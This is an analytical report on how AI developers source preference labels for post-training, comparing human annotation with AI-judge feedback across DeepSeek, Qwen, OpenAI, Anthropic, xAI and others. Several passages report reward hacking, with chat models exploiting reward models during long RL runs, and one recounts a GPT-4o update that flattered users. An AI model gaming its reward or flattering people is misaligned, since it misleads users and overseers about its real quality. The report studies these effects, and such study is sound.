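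Human preferences may therefore have indirectly shaped Olmo 3 Think's preference data. Ai2 used no judge to make the pairs, but two Qwen3 models wrote them, and human preferences had probably influenced both models, the larger one directly and the smaller one through imitation. Nvidia's reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano started from Qwen3-235B, so it could carry some of the same preferences.

### Qwen's 2026 models

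Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 4B describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", with increasingly complex tasks. An environment is a setting in which a model acts and receives feedback, such as a simulated computer. A program can often check the outcome, for instance whether the model saved the right file, so a developer can expand this training without hiring more annotators. The quoted phrase doesn't identify the source of the rewards, and Alibaba could still have used human preferences for other tasks.

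Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that anyone could download earlier Qwen flagships, but not this one. Outsiders can pay to use Qwen4-Max, but they cannot train it further in the way that Ai2 and Nvidia trained open models. Alibaba did release the weights of a much smaller model in the same generation, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

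Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. We can learn little from such results about how a company collects or uses preference labels, because developers can use automatic tests instead of labels to reward good code.

### DeepSeek-V3 votes on its own answers

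DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In training the model, DeepSeek used automatic rules to set rewards wherever it could, such as for maths problems with a single answer or code that a program could test. A reward model covered the other prompts. If a question had a known answer that could take many forms, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For prompts with no correct answer, such as creative writing, its only inputs were the prompt and the response.

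DeepSeek built the reward model from the version of V3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning. The preference data included each reward and the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek considered including the reasoning useful against reward hacking.

V3 also judged its own answers to open-ended questions. DeepSeek followed Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and used the result of several votes by V3 as feedback. It tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench:

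| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with six votes | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Voting removed a fifth of V3's errors and helped most with reasoning. If each vote had an independent 87% chance of being right, a majority of six would be right about 98% of the time, counting ties as half right. The actual figure was 89.6%, so V3 must have repeated many of the same mistakes, which more votes would not correct.

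Using the votes as feedback can pass these repeated mistakes on to the next version of the model. For example, if V3 consistently overrates confident answers, its votes will reward confident answers during training. DeepSeek reports that the method greatly improved V3's results in subjective evaluations, but does not separate its effect from that of the rest of the training.

DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5, wrote the SFT responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, but human annotators still checked them for accuracy.

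### How DeepSeek made 66,000 pairs for R1

R1 is a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models for general prompts, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek used automatic checks for maths, code and logic, because it had found that chat models learned to exploit reward models during long training runs.

DeepSeek made the preference pairs for the helpfulness reward model as follows:

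1. It took prompts from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. None of the prompts were reasoning problems. Each had two candidate responses.
2. It asked V3 to act as the judge. V3 had to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then considered whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, whether it was creative where that mattered, and whether it left out anything important.
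3. V3 gave one of five verdicts: response A was significantly or slightly better, response B was significantly or slightly better, or the two were tied.
4. DeepSeek repeated this four times for each pair, randomly choosing which response to show as A, and averaged the results.
5. It kept the pair only if the average difference in score was greater than 1.

It also made sure that the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths across the whole dataset. This left 66,000 pairs.

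Guo and colleagues do not explain how DeepSeek turned the verdicts into numbers. A natural scale would be 2 for "significantly better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie, with negative numbers when the other response wins. On that scale, the filter would treat a pair of responses, X and Y, like this:

| Four verdicts, positive if X is better | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1, +1 | 1.5 | Keep, with X as the chosen response |
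| +2, +2, +2, −1 | 1.25 | Keep, with X as the chosen response |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1.0 | Discard |
| +2, +1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | Discard |

Under this scale, a pair needs at least one verdict of "significantly better" to pass, so the third pair fails even though V3 preferred X every time. The second pair passes despite a vote for Y. For Llama 3, Meta had also excluded weak preferences, but it relied on the grades its annotators chose.

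The shuffling reduces V3's bias towards a response's position but doesn't remove it completely. If V3 finds X slightly better, but also moves its verdict one step towards whichever response it reads first, it will give X +2 when X comes first and 0 when X comes second. The average then exceeds 1 only if X comes first in at least three of the four judgements, which has a 31% chance. Whether this pair enters the dataset would therefore depend on chance, though X would be the chosen response if it did. Nvidia avoided this problem for Nemotron-4 by showing its LLM judge each pair once in each order.

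Four matching verdicts from one model show that it is consistent, but people might still disagree with it. V3 chose the right response in only 79.8% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs. Cui and colleagues checked UltraFeedback against human choices, but Guo and colleagues describe no such check of the 66,000 pairs. They also do not name the models that wrote the candidate responses, so it is unclear whether any of the data were on-policy.

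Cost may not have been the main obstacle to using people. At a dollar per label, the lower end of Lambert's range for 2026, one human judgement for each pair would cost about $66,000. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1 at $82,000, plus $212,000 for an earlier experimental model and for creating the SFT data. At ten dollars per label, the judgements would cost about $660,000, more than twice the total for computing.

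### The 106,000 safety items

The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts, each with a response from a model and a label of "safe" or "unsafe". These are not preference labels, since each one concerns a single response. For labels like these, developers commonly use the loss:

−log σ(r) for a safe response, and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an unsafe one

For a response that the reward model scores at 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label is "safe" and 2.13 if it is "unsafe". Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score can be interpreted on its own, because zero means the reward model assigns equal probability to the two labels.

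Guo and colleagues write that the responses were "annotated" according to predefined safety guidelines, but when describing the dataset they don't say whether people or a model did this. The contributor list credits two researchers with leading data labelling for the whole project, which doesn't settle the question. An appendix adds to the confusion by describing the data for both reward models as ranked responses.

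The safety reward model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, so it could penalise dangerous instructions in either. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to limit that model's effect on how R1 reasoned.

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and received only the reward for that set. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to weight the two rewards against each other, unlike Google, which chooses a weight when it combines human and critic feedback for Gemini. The drawback is that the safety model would not lower the reward for an unsafe answer to a helpfulness prompt.

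R1 did worse than V3 on DeepSeek's own safety test, which has 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o judged 25.2% of R1's answers unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's, when neither model had an external safety filter. GPT-4o's judgements matched people's more than 95% of the time in a sample. A large safety dataset evidently did not guarantee a safer model. DeepSeek notes that stronger reasoning can make a harmful plan more workable.

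### Why the preference rewards ran for only 400 steps

DeepSeek trained R1 first with SFT on a few thousand examples, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and then with more SFT on about 800,000 examples. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and the two reward models only in the last 400. It found that more steps with the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

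The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), may make small errors in a reward model more important. GRPO has the chat model write several responses to a prompt and turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages that response:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5 give exactly the same advantages, although the gaps are a tenth as large. When good responses have nearly equal scores, a slight bias toward a particular phrase or layout can therefore have a large effect. The pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model included few such cases, because the filter had removed close comparisons.

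Stopping early gives the chat model less time to find these weaknesses, and it also limits how many prompts the reward models are used on. In the first round of reinforcement learning, each step used 32 prompts. If the last round did the same, 400 steps would cover 12,800 prompts, some of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek had collected 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, so it would have used less than a sixth of them in this phase.

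Guo and colleagues report 66,000 preference pairs and 66,000 helpfulness prompts for reinforcement learning, but do not say whether the prompts are the same. If they are, the reward model had already been trained on each prompt with two other responses, and its scores might be less reliable on new prompts than during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also used a rule that needed no labels, rewarding R1 for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. This discouraged R1 from mixing Chinese and English. In a test on a smaller model, the reward made the language of the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning that is easier to read.

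For tasks with no reliable reward, Guo and colleagues report that they had people help create supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Annotators rewrote some of an early model's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model used these examples to rewrite more of the reasoning, and people checked the results.

### The rise on Arena Hard

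The last round of reinforcement learning brought large gains on benchmarks with LLM judges:

| Benchmark | R1 before the last round | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard (difficult user prompts) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

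The Arena Hard result warrants some caution because DeepSeek labelled its preference pairs using the benchmark's own prompt format. V3 produced the training labels under the same kind of instructions that GPT-4 Turbo used to judge the final model. R1 may have become more helpful in general, but it was also trained using labels that closely matched the benchmark's marking scheme.

The score on AlpacaEval 2 rose by even more, so the improvement was not limited to one prompt format. However, GPT-4 Turbo also judged that benchmark, and V3 and GPT-4 Turbo may share preferences that people do not have. An LLM judge's preferences cannot explain the rise on IFEval. DeepSeek links R1's good result there to the instruction-following data added in the final stages of SFT and reinforcement learning. Those data, along with 1,300 steps without preference rewards, could also explain part of the gains in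 chat.

About a week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model in an Arena ranking based on human votes and adjusted for length and formatting. This suggests that people liked R1's answers for more than their style. The ranking does not show how much the 66,000 AI-labelled pairs contributed, because voters did not compare the final R1 with the version before the last round.

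### V4 becomes its own reward model

Guo and colleagues expected that extending reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing would require a more robust reward model. DeepSeek trained its V4 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, with a generative reward model that evaluates responses against rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this replaces the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation.

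DeepSeek had the model in training judge its own answers. It used reinforcement learning to improve both the answers and the judgements, reasoning that a model that gets better at solving problems should also get better at assessing solutions. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this required only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The paper does not give the size of this set or specify whether the annotations were comparisons, scores or something else.

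It also gives no formula for rewarding the judgements. DeepSeek could have compared them with its human annotations, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano. If so, even a small set of annotations could affect how V4 judged a large number of responses. Outsiders cannot estimate that effect without the formula or the number of annotations.

When a single network is both chat model and judge, the judge improves as the chat model does. Nvidia had found that its larger chat models could exploit smaller reward models, which is less likely when one network does both jobs. But a gap in the network's factual knowledge affects both roles, so it can give a wrong answer and then miss the error when scoring it. DeepSeek describes V4's scoring as highly robust, but does not support this with a test of how often the judgements match people's. Such a test would be useful given V3's repeated mistakes on RewardBench.

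Much of this procedure came from V3.2, the previous version. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as maths and coding, using SFT and then reinforcement learning with rewards suited to each area. V3.2's training also had a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes responses and learns from more than ten specialist teachers. The loss is:

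loss = w₁ × D(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × D(student, teacher 2) + …

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from a teacher's. Each w is the weight DeepSeek gives to one teacher. If the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.51. D is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

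A human annotation can therefore affect V4 by changing how a specialist judges responses. Those judgements change how the specialist writes, and the student learns to write in a similar way. Nvidia used a comparable arrangement for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The weight given to each teacher also affects how strongly a specialist's preferences influence the final model, and *DeepSeek-V4* says only that these weights usually reflect the teacher's importance.

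### Where people still judge DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek gives more detail about how people evaluated V4 than about the annotations used to train it. Annotators compared the larger V4 model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had produced each response. They considered whether the response completed the task, followed the instructions, was accurate and coherent, and looked good. V4 won or tied 63% of the time. If each task produced one judgement, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so V4 might lose slightly more than half of such comparisons.

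The annotators' ratings also showed weaknesses that a single win rate would not show. V4 sometimes missed formatting instructions, had trouble condensing long texts and produced slides that needed better visual design. DeepSeek chose human evaluation for these tasks because automated measures often miss what makes a response to an open-ended request good.

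## What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI say about their annotators

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the weights of their newest models private and publish less about preference labels than DeepSeek did for R1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, nearly all of them about safety tests and benchmarks, and describes the people who compare responses in two sentences.

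### OpenAI's changing sentence about people

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, mentions aligning the model to human preferences during post-training as one example of how the company reduces risk, but does not specify whose preferences it used. Two years earlier, OpenAI had reported how many contractors it used for InstructGPT, how it selected them and how often they agreed with one another.

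In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI gives a broader list: public information, information from partners, and information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". "Human trainers" probably includes annotators, but the statement groups them with ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's own staff. It could cover writing an example answer, correcting one or choosing between two. OpenAI repeated the wording for GPT-5.6 and again in that model's August 2026 update.

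OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, omits this wording and mentions only "diverse datasets" and the filtering applied to them. OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, but not where the rewards come from. It attributes part of Astra's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". The grader could be a person, a reward model, an LLM judge or an automatic check.

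OpenAI was still using human data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the European market dated one day before the card, lists human-generated text among the training data. OpenAI adds that it and its vendors create data, and that "experienced professionals" helped produce examples of real-world knowledge work. It does not name the vendors or describe what these people did. The professionals may have written tasks and answers without comparing any responses.

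Feedback from users can also change a model's behaviour considerably, without any annotator taking part. In May 2025, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered people. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-up becomes a preference label only if the developer pairs the rated response with another.

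### Anthropic's passage on crowd workers

Anthropic said in its Claude 3 model card of March 2024 that several "data work platforms" managed its annotators, who chose preferred responses, evaluated responses for qualities such as accuracy, and tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. It said it used this work mainly for technical safety research, and used selected parts to train models.

Anthropic has since shortened the passage and dropped that distinction. In the Fable 5.1 card, it writes that workers "help improve our models through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It promises to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to safe workplaces. Its contracts also require the platforms to follow Anthropic's wellness standards for crowd workers.

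This text has barely changed between models. The clause in the Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026, which ConductAtlas reproduces, differs only by one "as" and some punctuation. Anthropic also included a section on crowd workers in the cards for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 5 (July 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the opening section of November's Fable 5.2 card and earlier versions, so the passage probably appears in that card and in September's Opus 5.5 card.

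The passage establishes that people still compare responses for Anthropic, while OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does not establish whether they still do so for OpenAI. Anthropic's terms are hard to check because "fair and ethical" has no agreed threshold, and the company does not publish the wellness standards or the contracts that contain them. Google's 2023 commitment to pay at least a local living wage gave outsiders a standard to compare with actual pay.

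Anthropic has also become less specific about its training methods. In May 2025, it said it had trained Claude 4 using human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits. The Fable 5.1 card refers to "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. The only sign in its introduction that human comparisons were used is the phrase "preference selection".

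### xAI's list of methods

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, from August 2025, covers training in one short section. The data include material from users or contractors and from third parties working for xAI. The company then lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by models among its reinforcement learning methods, and also mentions supervised fine-tuning.

xAI describes the kinds of reward fairly clearly but is vague about the people involved. It says it used both human and AI judgements, while the training sections for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 do not specify whether both were used. xAI does not report how much each contributed, or whether the contractors gave the feedback.

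| Item | OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude 4 to Fable 5.1 | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | "Human trainers" until August 2026, then no mention | Crowd workers | Contractors |
| Their tasks | To "provide or generate" information | Preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing | Not given |
| Vendors | Not named | Unnamed data work platforms | Unnamed third parties |
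| Pay | Not given | "Fair and ethical", with no rates | Not given |
| Annotation guidelines | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Number of labels | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### What the companies tell outside assessors

Every developer fills in the same European form, but none of its main categories is for annotators' work, so developers can report the same kind of data in different places. OpenAI mentioned its vendors and professionals under "other sources". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) uses that space for books and other physical texts the company had acquired. Any data from crowd workers might instead belong under private datasets from third parties, which Anthropic describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types".

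Anthropic lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" for both text and images. This is more direct than anything in OpenAI's form, but the preference labels could come from people or models. Anthropic also says it may train on chats that users rate with the feedback buttons, and on data from its employees' use of internal models. Employees are unusual users because many of them know what the company wants the model to do, so any labels based on their reactions may reflect that knowledge.

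xAI answered "yes" to all six main categories of data for Grok 4.5, according to the blog post *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. These are public, licensed, private, crawled, user and synthetic data. Even a complete set of answers doesn't show whether xAI paid anyone to compare responses. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers graded the forms for usefulness and gave Grok 4.5 a C, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each got a D+. The grades cover the whole form, so they are not evidence that xAI is more open about annotation.

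*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether developers disclose their main sources of new human-generated data and the instructions they give to the workers. It assessed OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and xAI on Grok 3. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI submitted its own report, while the index team prepared the reports for Anthropic and xAI.

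OpenAI wrote its own report, which allowed it to include facts it had never published, and companies that did this generally scored much higher. Even so, Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not: payments to people who find bugs, and how long the company keeps data. OpenAI therefore earned no point for human-generated data, instructions or labour practices that Anthropic did not also earn. Both companies may have earned no points on these questions, as Amazon did on several of them. xAI shared the lowest overall score.

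### The Model Spec and the constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. These have a different purpose from annotation guidelines, though people sometimes treat them as a substitute. A statement of intended behaviour describes a good answer but doesn't necessarily explain how to rank two flawed ones. The guidelines for Nvidia's HelpSteer3, by contrast, tell annotators which response to prefer when one is more accurate and the other is better written, and when to skip a task.

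OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to filling this gap. In May 2024, when OpenAI first published it, the company said it intended researchers and annotators to use it as guidelines for creating RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the published version, but had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation. The Model Spec gives some idea of what OpenAI's annotators may have read, but it is not a copy of their instructions.

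OpenAI also has more detailed rules. For users under 18, OpenAI says the Model Spec sets out principles, which it applies through "age-specific provisions in our safety policies". For example, an annotator might have to compare two answers to a teenager's question about dieting, one giving general advice about meals and the other suggesting talking to a doctor. Both answers may fit a principle about protecting teenagers, so the choice would depend on the detailed provision. OpenAI describes some of the topics these provisions cover but does not reproduce them in the card.

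*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) explains that when instructions are too loose, annotators may fall back on their own biases. For example, they may favour answers to requests about self-harm that give an American helpline number, which would not help people elsewhere. A reward model trained on those labels would give higher scores to answers with the American number, and nobody could trace the cause from a public document that only instructs the model to be supportive.

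OpenAI also uses written policies for AI feedback. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues, describes the method for its o-series reasoning models:

1. A model receives a prompt along with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. An LLM judge that can also read the policy scores the result, and OpenAI keeps the good examples.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to recall the policy by itself.
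4. During reinforcement learning, an LLM judge with access to the policy scores new answers.

The method needs no answers written or labelled by people. The judge replaces the annotator and uses the policy instead of annotation guidelines. People still write the policy, and their influence on each score depends on how the judge interprets it.

In Anthropic's original *Constitutional AI* paper (2022), Bai and colleagues had an AI judge compare responses, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 for each comparison. The judge's probability for each response became the reward model's training target. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. With a target of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the preferred response 0.41 points higher than the other. Apple's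 target for a "negligibly better" response gives a gap of 0.62, so even the strongest of Anthropic's limited labels counted as very weak preferences.

That paper also reports how many comparisons came from humans and how many came from AI, counts that Anthropic now leaves out of its cards. The researchers used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

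Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses that fit the constitution's values. The rankings are AI feedback, so Anthropic is explicit that a model makes some of its preference labels. It does not report how many of the labels come from a model, or what happens when they conflict with the crowd workers' choices.

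Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, and also gives the model more specific guidelines in some areas. A crowd worker might see neither, or only a short set of instructions based on them. xAI's nearest equivalent is the set of Grok system prompts it began publishing in May 2025. These steer a finished model in use, so they show even less about how anyone judged responses during training.

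### What journalists found about the vendors

Journalists have seen some instructions that the companies do not publish. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. The files concerned work for Google, Meta and xAI, and some were marked confidential. They included at least seven Google instruction manuals on what was wrong with the chatbot Bard and how Scale AI's contractors should improve its answers.

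One set of files described an xAI project called Xylophone, which aimed to make a model better at conversation and included 700 prompts on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. The files are good evidence that xAI used an outside vendor and wanted help with conversational style. They do not show how many of the resulting answers or judgements xAI used, or whether the project produced any preference labels.

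A month later, Business Insider described a spreadsheet that Surge AI, another annotation company, had made for people working on Anthropic's models. It listed websites they could use as sources, including Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and websites they had to avoid, including *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it.

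If that is right, a vendor can add rules that affect annotators' work without the developer's knowledge. Even a complete set of Anthropic's guidelines would leave out some of the instructions annotators followed. Rules added by vendors would also help explain why Meta saw different results from different vendors for Llama 2. But the list concerned sources, and its existence doesn't show that it changed which responses annotators preferred.

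xAI has employed many of its annotators directly, under the title "AI tutor". In February 2025, Business Insider reported that their training documents told them to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. This is much more specific than the words "human feedback" in the Grok 4 card. In September, the same outlet reported that xAI had dismissed at least 500 people from its annotation team. The team's main chat channel had had more than 1,500 members, which gives a rough idea of its size but not of how many members compared responses.

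The most detailed reports about working conditions concern GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff assess answers from Google's Gemini. In December 2024, TechCrunch compared two versions of their guidelines. Under the earlier version, annotators could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise it required, such as in coding or maths. Under the newer one, they had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. An annotator who can't check a technical answer is more likely to reward clear writing or a confident tone. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia instead recruited people with suitable degrees or work experience.

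The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) reports starting pay of $16 an hour for general annotators and $21 for specialists. Some annotators said their deadlines had become much shorter. Google told the newspaper that the ratings are one of many measures it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its models.

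Google's statement makes it hard to connect the guidelines with training. If the ratings are used only to evaluate Gemini, a mistaken rating would not be used to train a reward model, but it could still influence which version Google released or which weakness its researchers tried to fix. Google has separately confirmed that it trains Gemini on human preference data, but neither its reports nor the newspaper's account shows whether GlobalLogic's staff supplied any of it.

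WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people working on Google's AI products through GlobalLogic had lost their jobs. Documents the magazine saw suggested that GlobalLogic was using the annotators' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Such a system might replace the annotators, and its labels would count as AI feedback even though it was trained on their work.

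## What share of the labels is human

The human share of a model's preference labels is the number of labels people made divided by the total number of labels, and few developers publish both figures. The table has one row per developer, covering whichever of its models since 2024 has the most useful figures.

| Developer and model | Human labels | Total | What the figures count | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
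| Ai2, Tülu 3 | 0 | 354,192 | Preference pairs | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon, Nova | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apple, 2025 models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0 | 66,000 | Preference pairs for helpfulness | 0% |
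| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Not stated, but at most 46,842 | About 1.1 million | Preference pairs | At most 4% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B | About 20,000 | Not stated, but about 1.46 million from the sizes of the training sets | SFT examples and preference pairs together | Under 2% |
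| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, InternLM2 | Not stated | Up to 2.4 million | Preference pairs | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhipu, ChatGLM | 221,866 | 221,866 | Comparisons for the reward model | 100% |

Eight of the 14 developers give neither number. Apple and Meta describe annotators comparing text responses, so their human shares could be close to 100%. The published information on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI hardly narrows the range of possible shares.

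The human shares that can be calculated are not comparable. Nvidia's figure includes SFT examples as well as preference pairs, and DeepSeek's figure of zero covers only one of R1's two reward models. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI gives complete counts, which put the human share at 43%, but that figure combines helpfulness comparisons, all made by people, with harmlessness comparisons, all made by a model.

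The human share also depends on whether one counts pairs or judgements. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had an LLM judge vote 32 times on each of about 106,000 pairs of responses, or 3.4 million votes in all. If they had added 10,000 pairs that a person judged once each, people would have labelled about 9% of the pairs but made only 0.3% of the judgements. The number of judgements per pair varies with how the developer picks the two responses. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compare methods that each produce one pair from the 30 responses to a prompt. Depending on the method, a judge assesses none, two, four or all 30 of them.

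### Direct and inherited labels

A human label on a pair of responses is direct if a person compared the two, and inherited if a model labelled the pair after learning from people's comparisons of other responses.

The human share of labels can understate how much annotators influence a model. Suppose a developer pays for 10,000 human comparisons, trains a reward model on them and uses it to rank 1 million pairs of model-written responses. People made about 1% of the 1,010,000 labels. But if the annotators had made the opposite choice every time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores would have their signs flipped, and the reward model would ideally reverse its ranking of all 1 million pairs. If the developer also left the 10,000 human pairs out of the chat model's training, the share of its training labels that came directly from people would fall to zero, but the annotators would have almost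 as much influence as before.

A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text, and that earlier learning affects how it applies the annotators' choices to new responses.

A second developer has an LLM judge from another company label all 1 million pairs. The direct share is 0%, but the other company may have trained the judge on 10,000 human comparisons or on 10 million, so the second pipeline could contain far more human judgement than the first. That judgement is also harder to check, because the second developer has never seen the labels used to train the judge. The first developer can reread its annotation guidelines and have other people repeat some of the comparisons.

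Nemotron-4 340B is close to the first case, because Nvidia trained its reward model on about 10,000 rated pairs. Phi-4 and Tülu 3 are close to the second, because GPT-4o judged most of their pairs. Adding up inherited labels across developers would not work either, because any comparisons OpenAI used for GPT-4o would be counted twice, for Microsoft and for Ai2.

### Rufus-Air, a recipe with no new annotation

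In September 2026, a team at Amazon published *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe whose human preferences all come from existing sources. The team started from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air base model, which has 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages without commissioning any human annotation. They took all 9 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets. The six stages after SFT use automatic checks and LLM judges.

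The team calls the last stage RLHF, but defines this as reinforcement learning against a learned reward model rather than directly from human labels. For the reward model, the team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download.

The prompts for this stage came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons by Anthropic's human annotators, and 75,815 of its pairs remained after filtering. The team used the human choices only to analyse the dataset. During training, the chat model wrote new responses to the prompts and the Skywork reward model scored them. The team also tried prompts from Nvidia's HelpSteer3, but the reward model struggled to score responses to them reliably, and the chat model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

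The last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena Hard v2's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Zhipu's chat version of the same base model scored 60.3% on creative writing. Zhipu used annotators' comparisons for the GLM-4.5 family, but the two versions differ in too many other ways to tell whether those labels explain the higher score.

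Rufus-Air's direct human share is zero. Its inherited labels come from several places:

| Step behind Rufus-Air | Human labels |
|---|---|
| New annotation by Amazon | 0 |
| Pairs that people verified for the Skywork reward model | Fewer than 500,000 |
| HelpSteer2 pairs in Skywork's starting dataset | 7,221 |
| Training of the LLM judges that Skywork used | Not stated |
| Training of Qwen3 8B, from which Skywork built the reward model | Not stated |
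| Training of the models that wrote SFT responses | Not stated |

The second figure is from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes reward models trained on 26 million pairs. People therefore verified less than 2% of the pairs. The true share may be much lower, because the paper also reports that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or 0.3–0.5% of the pairs. Annotators could consult search engines and language models as long as they made the final judgement themselves, so even these labels are not purely human.

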